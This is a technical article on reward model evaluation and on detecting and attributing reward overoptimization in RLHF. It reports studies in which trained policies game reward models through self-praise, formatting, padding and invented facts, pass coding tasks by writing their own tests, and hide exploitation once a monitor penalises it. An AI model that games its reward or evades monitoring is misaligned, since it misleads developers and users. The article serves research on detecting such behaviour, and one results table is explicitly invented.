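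The design of the benchmark explains some of the weak predictions. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 designs using mathematics problems, where correctness is objective. For such problems, RewardBench pairs correct human solutions with incorrect ones from a version of GPT-4. The human solutions are much shorter, so a reward model can do well by preferring short answers. Accuracy on these pairs explained at most about 3% of the variation in how badly 14 reward models overoptimized under best-of-n. A design with three correct and three incorrect answers per problem, drawn from many models, explained 84% to 94%, depending on the policy.

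The designs that best predicted overoptimization under best-of-n did not best predict PPO results. One design explained about 90% of the variation in overoptimization under best-of-n but 74% of the variation after PPO, while another explained more than 83% of the variation after PPO. Kim and colleagues warn against tuning a benchmark to match one training method too closely.

### Why equally accurate reward models can train different policies

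Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, but mistakes have different effects on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this for a simplified policy. In the simplest case, training changes the policy's tendency to give an answer y at a rate of

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and r(y) is its reward. Common answers therefore get a stronger push than rare ones.

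Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer (true quality 0.5) 60% of the time, a bad one (0) 35% of the time and an excellent one (1) 5% of the time. If the reward equals true quality, the average reward is 0.35. Training pushes the policy toward each answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 for the mediocre answer and 0.05 × 0.65, or about 0.03, for the excellent one, so training at first mostly reinforces the mediocre answer. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stay stuck near such an answer for an arbitrarily long time.

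Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of 0. The average drops to 0.05, and the pushes become −0.03 for the mediocre answer and 0.05 for the excellent one. The policy moves straight towards the excellent answer. The reward model would score lower on a benchmark for failing to rank the mediocre answer above the bad one, but here the error speeds up learning.

Other errors barely affect training, at least for a while, because they are wrong scores for answers the policy almost never gives, and the scores are not enormous. The same error can be serious for a policy that gives the answer often, which is one reason a single benchmark score cannot suit every starting policy. Shang and colleagues built versions of accuracy that account for how harmful each error is. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations were still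 sometimes weak.

For judge models that explain their choices, checking the explanation may help. In *R-Align* (2026), the judges' accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark correlated at 0.37 with the performance of the policies they trained. A score that also took account of the judges' reasoning correlated at 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, so accuracy alone was unlikely to separate good judges from poor ones.

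Raychev and colleagues found a similar problem when comparing two checkpoints of the same reasoning judge. The judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but training with the earlier checkpoint produced the better policy. A developer can use a benchmark to reject poor reward models, then train a short run with each remaining candidate and compare the policies.

### A results table and a rule for declaring no difference

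The table below can serve as a template. Its results are invented and cover three strengths of KL penalty, β, with four seeds each and a horizon of 800 steps. Before training, the developer chose the win rate of each run's selected checkpoint on new prompts as the main measure. Except in the rows for completed runs and standard deviation, each figure is an average over the four runs at that β.

| | β = 0.02 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
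|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Proxy gain at step 800, in standard deviations | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Win rate at step 800 | 51% | 59% | 57% |
| Win rate over steps 600–800 | 53% | 60% | 57% |
| Win rate of the selected checkpoint on new prompts (main measure) | 62% | 63% | 58% |
| Standard deviation of the main measure between seeds | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
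| KL at the selected checkpoint | 24 nats | 21 nats | 15 nats |
| Human win rate of the selected checkpoint | 60% | 62% | 58% |

A note under the table should name the opponent, the judge and the number of prompts, and list any runs that crashed.

The rule for reading the table also has to come first:

1. Choose the smallest difference worth acting on, such as 4 points.
2. Treat each run as one observation and calculate a 95% interval for the difference between two settings.
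3. If the whole interval lies between −4 and 4 points, declare no meaningful difference.
4. If the interval extends beyond that range but excludes zero, declare one setting better.
5. In all other cases, call the result undecided.

With four runs per setting and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each interval extends about 2.6 points either way. The difference between β = 0.05 and β = 0.02 is 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.6, so under the rule the difference is not meaningful. Both settings beat β = 0.10, by 5 and 4 points, with intervals that exclude zero. With many settings, the intervals should be wider to allow for the number of comparisons.

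A small experiment can miss a large effect, so an interval that includes zero is not enough to conclude that two settings do not differ. If the standard deviation between seeds were 3 points, an interval from four runs per setting would be too wide to fit between −4 and 4, as the rule requires, so no result could count as no difference. Nine runs per setting would narrow the interval to about 3 points either side of the estimate. With one run per setting, as in most of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, this interval cannot be calculated and the result stays undecided.

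When two settings show no meaningful difference, the developer can choose between them on other grounds. In this example, β = 0.05 is safer. Its win rate at step 800 is 8 points higher than that of β = 0.02, so the developer will lose less if a future run saves the wrong checkpoint.

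## Finding the step at which exploitation began

A run whose win rate fell late in training may still contain a good earlier checkpoint. Knowing the onset, the step at which the policy began to exploit the proxy, helps the developer decide how far back to go. A developer who plans to fix the reward and resume training should restart from before the onset. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found overoptimization difficult to reverse. The onset also shows which saved answers to discard, because models later trained on answers generated after it could learn the same shortcut.

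Exploitation can begin well before the win rate peaks. A policy's answers may start to flatter readers while still becoming more accurate, and people may prefer each new checkpoint to the last for hundreds of steps. A developer who only wants to release the best existing checkpoint should therefore look for the peak.

### Why the proxy curve does not show the onset

Suppose a judge model scores answers from 0 to 1 but wrongly adds 0.5 to any answer that praises itself. Over 100 steps, the mean score rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The score curve would look the same whether the answers improved by 0.10 or self-praise spread to a fifth of them with no improvement.

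A sudden acceleration in the proxy score is worth investigating, but it isn't proof of exploitation, because the score also jumps when a policy learns something useful, such as finishing its answers within the length cap. The reference judgement shows when quality fell, but it is usually available at only a few checkpoints, and the shortcut may have appeared much earlier than the fall. The best evidence of when exploitation began is in the saved answers.

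### Searching the saved answers

This procedure needs only ordinary logs and a reference judgement at two checkpoints:

1. Read about 50 answers from the start of the run and 50 from the end, to the same prompts. Include some of the highest-scoring late answers.
2. Write down a specific guess about the shortcut, such as "the answer ends by claiming that it meets every requirement", and a rule for recognising it.
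3. Count the matching answers at every saved step, and plot their share.
4. Find the interval in which the share rises. If a person has to apply the rule, bisect: check the middle step, keep the half of the run in which the share goes from low to high, and repeat.
5. Read answers from several steps inside that interval to check that the rule matches the intended behaviour.
6. Ask the reference judges to compare a checkpoint from just before the rise with one from just after it.

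For a run of 800 steps with answers saved every 10 steps, bisecting cuts the reading from about 4,000 answers to 350. Such a run has 81 sets of answers, and bisecting requires reading 50 answers from only seven of them. It works only if the share of answers showing the exploit rises once and stays high, so a few evenly spaced steps are worth checking first.

A sample of 50 answers is large enough to show a shortcut spreading from 5% to 60% of answers, but too small to pinpoint the step at which it first appeared. If 5% of answers contain the shortcut, a sample of 50 will miss it about 8% of the time. A program that searches for a phrase can check all 500 answers at every step, which locates the start much more precisely.

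Some words will become more common by chance, or because the policy has learned to write better. To guard against chance, the developer can form the guess using half of the prompts and count occurrences in answers to the other half. The last step of the procedure checks for real improvement by having people compare later answers with earlier ones. Suppose the shortcut spreads between steps 300 and 400, and the proxy scores predict that the later answers will win 60% of these comparisons. If people choose the later answers only 48% of the time, the higher score did not reflect an improvement that they value. About 140 comparisons give an 80% chance of telling these two rates apart. If people do prefer the later answers 60% of the time, the feature may be one they like, and the developer needs another guess. Measuring how much reward the feature itself earned takes a separate test.

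Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) warn in *SimHack* that when training penalises the exploitation a monitor detects, the policy may learn to hide it, so the number of detected cases can fall while the exploitation continues.

### An experiment with a known shortcut

In an ordinary run, nobody knows the true onset, so there is nothing to check a search against. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to a judge. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades each answer against a rubric and gives a clean score. The other checks only whether the answer contains a chosen feature. The policy trains on

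training score = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. Because the program records both parts, the researchers can see how much of any rise comes from the bonus.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO, and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The four features were particular words or phrases, friendly closing remarks, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. They tested each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, which made eight runs.

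The onset is the first step at which two measures both pass their thresholds:

- the average gap between the training score and the clean score
- the share of high-scoring answers that contain the shortcut, according to fixed text-matching rules

High-scoring means a training score of at least 0.99. The researchers first averaged each measure over five neighbouring steps, then combined three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the 12 pairs gives a candidate onset. The researchers report the most common candidate as the onset, with an interval from the earliest candidate to the latest.

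| Dataset and shortcut | Onset | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, friendly closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, set phrase | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

No exploitation appeared in the other two runs, which rewarded friendly closings on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that these features are so rare in answers to those prompts that the policy would have needed much more training to find them. A run with a biased judge can therefore show no exploitation because it ended too soon.

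The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly the shortcut was associated with successful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds of finding the shortcut in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, so a ratio of 1 means no association. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain the shortcut, the ratio is (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90), or 2.25.

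Shortcuts with higher odds ratios generally had earlier onsets, probably because training reinforces every feature of a successful answer, including those that did not contribute to its success. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so training on the clean score worked against it at first. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but with six runs, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The three earliest shortcuts also had odds ratios close to 1, so a shortcut can spread quickly without being associated with good answers. The researchers found the same relationship when they changed the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0.

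A shortcut seems to spread faster after its onset when the policy can produce it more easily. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the three-part format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. Because it spread so slowly, a small change in threshold moves the onset by many steps, which explains the wide interval in the table.

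### What the CHERRL onset measures

The gap for a single answer is either 0 or 0.5, so an average gap of 0.10 means a fifth of the answers earned the bonus. Both measures therefore track how common the shortcut is, not whether the clean score has stopped rising. An onset at step 68 means the shortcut had become common by then, but quality may have started to suffer later or not at all.

The shortcuts affected the final policies differently. On the HealthBench test, the starting policy scored 42.8 and a policy trained without any bonus scored 47.4. The policy that learned self-praise fell to 36.1. The policies that learned the set phrase and the friendly closing scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the starting policy, even though their shortcuts had spread before step 100. These two shortcuts seem to have reduced the improvement from training.

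Five of the researchers also rated the shortcut in 120 answers as absent, emerging or dominant, without knowing which step each answer came from. Their close agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90) supports the claim that people can recognise these shortcuts consistently, but it doesn't show that 20% is a better threshold than 50%.

The experiment is also simpler than ordinary training. It used one small policy and injected one bias at a time, with a large, all-or-nothing bonus. A real judge may slightly favour long, confident and well-formatted answers, and a policy could exploit all three preferences at once. A larger policy might also find shortcuts that no text-matching rule would catch.

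### Can a program find the onset?

Wang, Hao and colleagues used the six runs with known onsets to test automatic detectors. Their own detector is a language model agent that reads the logs with tools for sampling answers, counting patterns and running Python code. They gave it the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores, but didn't give it the clean scores or tell it what the bias was. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with simpler monitors that examined three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, along with the policy's written reasoning.

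| Detector | Total error, in steps | Total error outside the intervals | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
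| Fixed-step monitor, no scores | 217 in three runs | 172 in three runs | 3 |
| Fixed-step monitor, with scores | 300 in three runs | 255 in three runs | 3 |

The best agent was off by an average of 20 steps per run. Most of its error came from the run with the three-part format, where it chose step 383 instead of 301, still within the interval. The fairest comparison is with Claude Code using the same language model, which had a total error 78 steps larger. This suggests that the specialised tools and search method helped, but a total over six runs can depend heavily on a single failure. The format run accounted for 180 of Claude Opus's 274 steps of error, and one of the self-praise runs accounted for 302 of Claude Haiku's 420.

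Both fixed-step monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. A medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal, and it becomes suspicious only when the phrase appears far more often than it did at earlier steps. The monitors judged each step separately, so they could not make that comparison. Three answers are also too small a sample to catch a shortcut reliably, since if a fifth of the answers contain one, the chance of seeing it in the sample is only 49%.

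The successful searches resembled the manual procedure above. The agent sampled the whole run, picked a candidate shortcut, measured its frequency at several steps and narrowed the interval. In one development run, an agent using an older model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It correctly reported exploitation, which was obvious by the last checkpoint, but dated the onset to step 631. The shortcut had started spreading at step 116.

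An agent can also find nearly the right step but misidentify the shortcut. On the HealthBench run with the set phrase, the log-reading agent with the larger model was only 15 steps early but described the shortcut as self-praise. A developer who relied on that description might fix the wrong part of the rubric. All six test runs contained exploitation, so the totals don't show how often the agents would report exploitation in a run that had none. But the best agent cost only about 5 cents per run, so it is a cheap way to suggest where a person should look.

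### How much the onset varies between runs

Deng and colleagues use a stricter definition, placing the start of exploitation at the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the reward. They studied 325 runs on programming problems with known loopholes. One loophole let the policy pass by writing its own tests.

Exploitation often began at a different step when a run was repeated with the same settings. For each of eight settings, the researchers split ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict the median onset of the other. The average error was 23.5%, or 47 steps for a typical onset at step 200. The onset in one run therefore does not reliably show when to stop the next. For example, the gold score peaked near step 240 in one of Yang and colleagues' rubric runs, but stopping every later run there would end some too early and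 others too late.

How often a policy exploited the loophole before training did not reliably predict the onset either, because some policies that did so more often took longer to reach the 50% threshold. Sampling more answers per prompt tended to make exploitation begin earlier, probably because it gave the policy more chances to discover the loophole. Deng and colleagues got better predictions from a simulator that learns how behaviours spread between prompts. They fitted it to ten runs of a smaller model, and it predicted the median onset with an error of 11.3%. The simulator requires a label for every answer in those runs, which is feasible when a program can detect the loophole but much harder for essays or advice.

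Some runs never reach the threshold. Deng and colleagues record the final step of such runs as the onset, which works when every run has the same length. If one run ended at step 400 and another at step 800, reporting "not reached by step 400" is clearer than treating 400 as an onset.

### How quickly an evaluation can reveal a decline

Finding the onset afterwards saves a checkpoint, but noticing a decline during the run also saves computing time. The delay depends first on how often the developer evaluates. Suppose there is an evaluation every E steps, and the developer stops after k declines in a row. If the win rate peaks between two evaluations, the later one may still be higher than the earlier one, so the first certain decline can come as late as the second evaluation after the peak. Without noise, the delay is at most

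(k + 1) × E

If a developer evaluates every 50 steps and waits for two declines in the human win rate, the second decline can appear as late as 150 steps after the peak. If human ratings take two days and the run completes 400 steps a day, waiting for ratings adds 800 steps to the delay, so the developer may not learn about the decline until 950 steps after the peak.

Noise often delays detection more than the interval between evaluations does. Suppose the reference evaluation uses the same 500 prompts for two checkpoints, and the difference between their win rates has a standard error of 2.2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a decline, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the true decline has to reach about 5.5 points. If the win rate falls by 2 points every 100 steps, this takes 275 steps, and the next evaluation may be up to 50 steps later. Evaluating every 25 steps instead of every 50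 would shorten the delay by at most 25 steps. Using 2,000 prompts would halve the decline needed and shorten the delay by almost 140 steps. If the win rate collapses suddenly, the interval matters more, because nearly all of the delay is the wait for the next evaluation.

### Stopping rules

The simplest rule stops training after a fixed number of consecutive declines in the evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on simulated RLHF runs. In 60% of them, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell, while in the rest it kept rising. With evaluations after every 15% of training and a threshold of two declines, the rule stopped 99.3% of the runs that peaked and only 1.5% of the others.

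Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. The rule needs two declines to stop a run, and infrequent evaluation can leave too few measurements after the peak to show them. With evaluations at 30%, 60% and 90%, for example, a run that peaks at 65% has only one left. Noise also made the rule less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to 0.12, the share of declining runs stopped fell from 100% to 70%, and the share of healthy runs stopped rose from 0% to 14%.

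Healthy runs in the simulator improved until the end, which makes them easy to recognise. Real win rates often level off, and the rule does much worse when they do. If the true win rate is flat and each measurement has independent noise, any three consecutive results have a one in six chance of being in falling order. Over 12 evaluations, the chance of at least one such sequence is about 85%. Requiring three declines in a row instead of two lowers that chance to 29% but lengthens the delay. The rule also ignores the size of each change, so it would stop a run that went from 62.0% to 61.9% to 61.8% but continue one that went from 62% to 56%, 57% and 55%.

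Ye and Benton used a stopping rule that considers how far the score has fallen. They trained policies to write stories and research plans, with Claude Opus models standing in for human experts. In one group of experiments, they collected about 100 expert grades every 50 steps and continued training if the expert score had fallen by less than one standard deviation since the previous checkpoint. Because the rule compares only with the previous checkpoint, it would never stop a run whose score fell by half a standard deviation each time. Tracking overoptimization and choosing between proxy rewards also used most of the expert grades in these experiments.

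A developer can avoid both problems by using a cheap alert followed by a more careful check:

1. At each evaluation, measure the win rate on the same 500 prompts and average it with the previous result.
2. Raise an alert if this average is at least 3 points below the highest earlier average, or if a known shortcut has become much more common.
3. After an alert, compare the best checkpoint so far with the latest one on 1,000 new prompts.
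4. Stop if the best checkpoint leads by more than two standard errors, which is about 3.2 points here. Otherwise continue, and use new prompts for the next check.

The alert can be fairly sensitive because a false alarm leads to only one extra comparison. That comparison uses new prompts because the best checkpoint's lead on the original ones is probably partly luck. If quality has not changed, each check has about a 2% chance of stopping the run by mistake, so even after five false alarms the total risk is only about 11%. If the win rate has fallen by 5 points, a check detects it about 88% of the time, and a decline that it misses will probably trigger another alert. Human raters should make the comparison in step 3 if the policy may have learned to exploit the judge model. This takes 2,000 ratings, which would cost $600 at the 30 cents per rating that Dubois and colleagues paid.

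Some evidence suggests that stopping training on an alert produces better policies. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. The resulting policy had a higher win rate than one trained to the end, and also beat one trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so we don't know whether people would have preferred the same checkpoint.

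## Finding what the extra reward was paid for

A capture index or a shortfall in win rate shows how much of a rise in proxy score the reference judgement does not support, but not which behaviour caused the rise. To identify that behaviour, the developer has to examine the saved answers, guess which feature raised the score, and test whether it accounts for the extra reward.

Wang and colleagues did this with a Qwen policy and a Llama policy, training each against a Qwen-based and a Llama-based reward model, with three seeds per combination. After 600 steps, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score.

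The two reward models were equally accurate, each agreeing with the gold score on 79.8% of held-out pairs. To match their accuracy, the researchers trained the Qwen-based model on 3,000 pairs and the Llama-based one on 20,000. They used only one reward model of each kind, so any difference between the two could come from the base model, the amount of data or chance.

An answer's excess reward is the normalised gap between its proxy and gold scores, and a run's excess is how much the average gap has grown since the starting policy.

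### Pairs with equal gold scores

Comparing two answers to the same prompt that have nearly equal gold scores but very different proxy scores is more useful than comparing high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues found in a pilot that the latter mostly turns up differences in quality. Suppose two answers about descaling a kettle both have a gold score of 0.8, but their proxy scores are 0.5 and 1.9. If only the second has headings and a closing summary, those features are worth testing.

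Wang and colleagues collected 228 such pairs, with gold scores at most 0.15 standard deviations apart. Some paired a policy's first and last answers to a prompt, and others came from best-of-n samples. A judge model listed the features that one answer had and the other lacked, without saying which answer was better. A program then grouped the 2,369 descriptions into 25 categories. These five appeared mainly in the answers with more excess reward:

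| Feature | Pairs in which the judge mentioned it | Share of mentions in which the answer with more excess had it |
|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 36% | 80% |
| Bulleted key points | 36% | 71% |
| Concluding summary | 29% | 91% |
| Disclaimers and caveats | 27% | 60% |
| Lists of external resources | 25% | 76% |

Self-praise was rare, and no answer contained text addressed to the grader.

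These descriptions are only guesses about what the reward model rewards. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested similar guesses from GPT-4o on three reward models. They added each guessed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35% to 38% of the guesses passed both tests, compared with 38% to 48% of guesses from models they trained on the results of such tests.

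Matched pairs also can't reveal a feature that the gold model overrates as much as the proxy does. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) that Skywork-V2-8B often favoured answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. Wang and colleagues' gold models come from the same series.

### Removing one feature at a time

A removal test deletes one feature from the answers, scores them again and measures how much of the excess disappears:

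share of excess = average of [excess(original) − excess(edited)] / the run's excess

Suppose a run has gained 1.5 standard deviations in proxy score and 0.9 in gold score, for an excess of 0.6. Stripping the formatting from its answers lowers the proxy score by 0.30 and the gold score by 0.12. This reduces the excess by 0.18, so formatting accounts for 30% of the original excess. The calculation must include the gold score because an answer without paragraphs or headings may really be worse.

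Wang and colleagues wrote programs to remove eight features: formatting, repeated sentences, restatements of the prompt, stock phrases, self-evaluation, concluding summaries, disclaimers and resource lists. The programs left the rest of the text unchanged. Checking the deletions is essential because a rule can remove the wrong text. Of the sentences the disclaimer rule removed, 87% were disclaimers. A ninth rule, meant to remove text addressed to the grader, matched legitimate content in all 20 cases the researchers checked.

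| Policy | Reward model | Proxy gain without a matching gold gain | Excess due to formatting | Excess due to all eight features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 41% | 35% | 30% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 61% | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 43% | at most 4% | 6% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 66% | at most 4% | 9% |

Formatting mattered most when the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen-based reward model. Under the Llama-based reward model, resource lists accounted for about 5% of the extra reward with either policy. A developer who studied only one of these runs could easily have blamed the wrong feature in another.

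The shares of separate features overlap, so they don't add up to the joint figure, and some are negative. Deleting concluding summaries increased the excess in most combinations because the gold score fell more than the proxy score, even though summaries had been the most one-sided feature in the matched pairs. This is probably because summaries tended to appear alongside other features that the reward models did overrate.

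Repeating the test at several checkpoints shows whether the policy learned the feature during training. With the Qwen policy and Qwen-based reward model, formatting's share of the excess reward rose from −20% at step 100 to 35% at step 600. The step 100 figure is less reliable because the share is calculated by dividing by the excess, which was still small. Best-of-n sampling, which only selects among the starting policy's answers, produced no excess from formatting.

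No combination of the eight features explained more than 30% of the excess. Part of the rest may not come from any feature, since noise alone can produce some excess.

A developer can check a removal test by adding a known bonus to the scores, as Wang, Hao and colleagues did with their biased judge. If every answer containing a certain phrase gets an extra 0.5 points, the test should attribute 0.5 points to that phrase.

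### Features that a program cannot delete

To remove a flattering tone or an overconfident claim, a language model has to rewrite the answer, and the rewrite usually changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with film reviews in *RATE*. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only how each review began. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the increase can't be attributed to the new opening alone.

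Their solution is to rewrite the answer twice. The second rewrite restores the original feature, and the developer compares the two rewritten versions:

effect of the feature = score of the version with it − score of the version without it

The second rewrite of the film review again began with a vowel and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. The method works if the unintended changes are about equally likely in both directions and affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

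Edited pairs also show whether people like the feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to vary length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers showed people 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority choices with those of four reward models. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. They disagreed only about 15% of the time on structure, such as numbered lists, because people usually preferred the structured version too.

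A feature that raises the proxy score is therefore not always a sign of exploitation. Wang and colleagues measured the excess they attributed to formatting (35%) against two gold models, and human readers might have thought some of that formatting was worth rewarding. A developer should show people the same edited pairs before penalising a feature.

If the matched pairs don't reveal an explanation, known biases are a reasonable place to start. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

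### Matched comparisons of length

The effect of length on reward is hard to test by cutting text from an answer, because this usually removes content too. Comparing long answers with short ones is also unreliable, since they often differ in other ways. In Reber and colleagues' tests, such comparisons gave much larger estimates of length's effect than double rewriting did.

Wang and colleagues used differences between seeds instead. At a given step, three runs with the same settings write answers of different lengths to the same prompt. The researchers subtracted the three-run average from each answer's length and scores, which removes the influence of the prompt and the step. They then estimated how much the scores change with length:

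share of excess = (slope of excess on log length × growth in log length) / the run's excess

| Policy | Reward model | Mean length in tokens, start and end | Proxy slope | Gold slope | Share of excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 224, 420 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 22% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 224, 308 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 14% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 218, 847 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 30% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 218, 553 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 22% |

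In the third row, the slope of the excess is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. Log length grew by about 1.36, so length is associated with about 0.14 standard deviations of excess, or 30% of the total.

The gold slopes suggest that the extra length was slightly useful in the Qwen policies' answers and slightly harmful in the Llama policies'. These are correlations, so a seed that produces longer answers may also differ in some other way that affects its scores. The shares of the excess explained by length also overlap with formatting. Even together, length and the eight features explain at most about half of the excess.

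### Length-controlled win rates

A win rate can also be too high because a judge prefers long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if the two answers had equal length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(policy wins) = sigmoid[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ tanh((Lₘ − L_b)/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

The policy is m and its opponent is b. The first term is the difference in their general quality. In the second, Lₘ and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the choice. Because tanh flattens out, a very large difference in length counts little more than a large one. The third term accounts for the difficulty of each prompt, γₓ. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all prompts with the length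 term set to zero.

Suppose θₘ − θ_b is 0.2, φ is 0.5 and the prompt term is zero. When the policy's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the length term is 0.5 × tanh(1), or 0.38, and the predicted chance of winning is sigmoid(0.2 + 0.38), or 64%. When the two answers are the same length, the predicted chance is sigmoid(0.2), or 55%.

Asking one GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose moved its raw win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Controlling for length also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98, although that improvement was not quite statistically significant.

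The regression can mislead when nearly all of a run's answers are longer than the opponent's, which may happen late in training. The data then contain few comparisons at equal length, so the result depends on the assumed formula. The regression can also mislead when many answers are very short. When the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, its raw win rate was 3.7% but its length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. A run with many truncated answers therefore needs fixing before anyone applies a length correction.

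A simpler method averages two win rates, one from pairs where the policy's answer is longer and one from pairs where it is shorter. This average becomes unstable when either group is small.

The same kind of regression works for human votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length, headers, bold text and lists, and found that length had by far the largest effect. Controlling for style lowered the ranks of GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini and raised that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

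### When longer answers are better

Longer answers are better when the extra text gives readers something they need, such as the steps of a calculation or a warning about a drug interaction. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), models asked for detail won more comparisons than models given no such request, and models asked to be concise won the fewest. The paper attributes this to the amount of information in the answers. Li and colleagues also warn that length may correlate with real quality, as when an answer to a reasoning question shows its working.

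In such cases a length-controlled win rate leaves out part of a real improvement, so the developer should report both it and the raw win rate. If the two differ widely, an editor can shorten a sample of answers from late in the run without dropping any information, and people can compare the shortened versions with the originals. If readers like the shortened versions at least as much, the extra length was padding. If the editor can't shorten the answers without losing useful content, the length was probably justified.

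### Questions with known answers

Ordinary prompts may rarely expose a particular fault in a policy. For example, few users ask about laws that do not exist, so a policy could become more willing to invent them without much effect on the evaluation scores. Probes are questions written to expose such a fault.

Wang and colleagues asked about roughly 300 invented studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies. One question was about the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". A model answering honestly would say that it can't verify the item. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions. A judge model labelled the answers, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline case.

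| Policy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented items given made-up details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, Qwen-based reward model | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, Llama-based reward model | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, Qwen-based reward model | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, Llama-based reward model | 2% | 98% | 30% |

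Policies trained against the Qwen-based reward model made up details in 97% to 100% of the probes, compared with 83% to 95% before training. Training against the Llama-based reward model changed behaviour far more. Those policies left 67% to 98% of the factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up. They had mostly stopped answering, which would have looked like greater honesty if they had been tested only on the invented items.

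Scoring the probe answers helps explain what happened. On the starting policies' answers, the Qwen-based reward model scored made-up details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. The Llama-based reward model showed no such preference on the Qwen policy's answers, but it scored made-up details 0.56 standard deviations higher on the Llama policy's answers. The Llama policy still learned to make up fewer details under that reward model. Responses that explained how to find the answer may have scored even higher, so a developer should score every kind of answer the policy might switch to.

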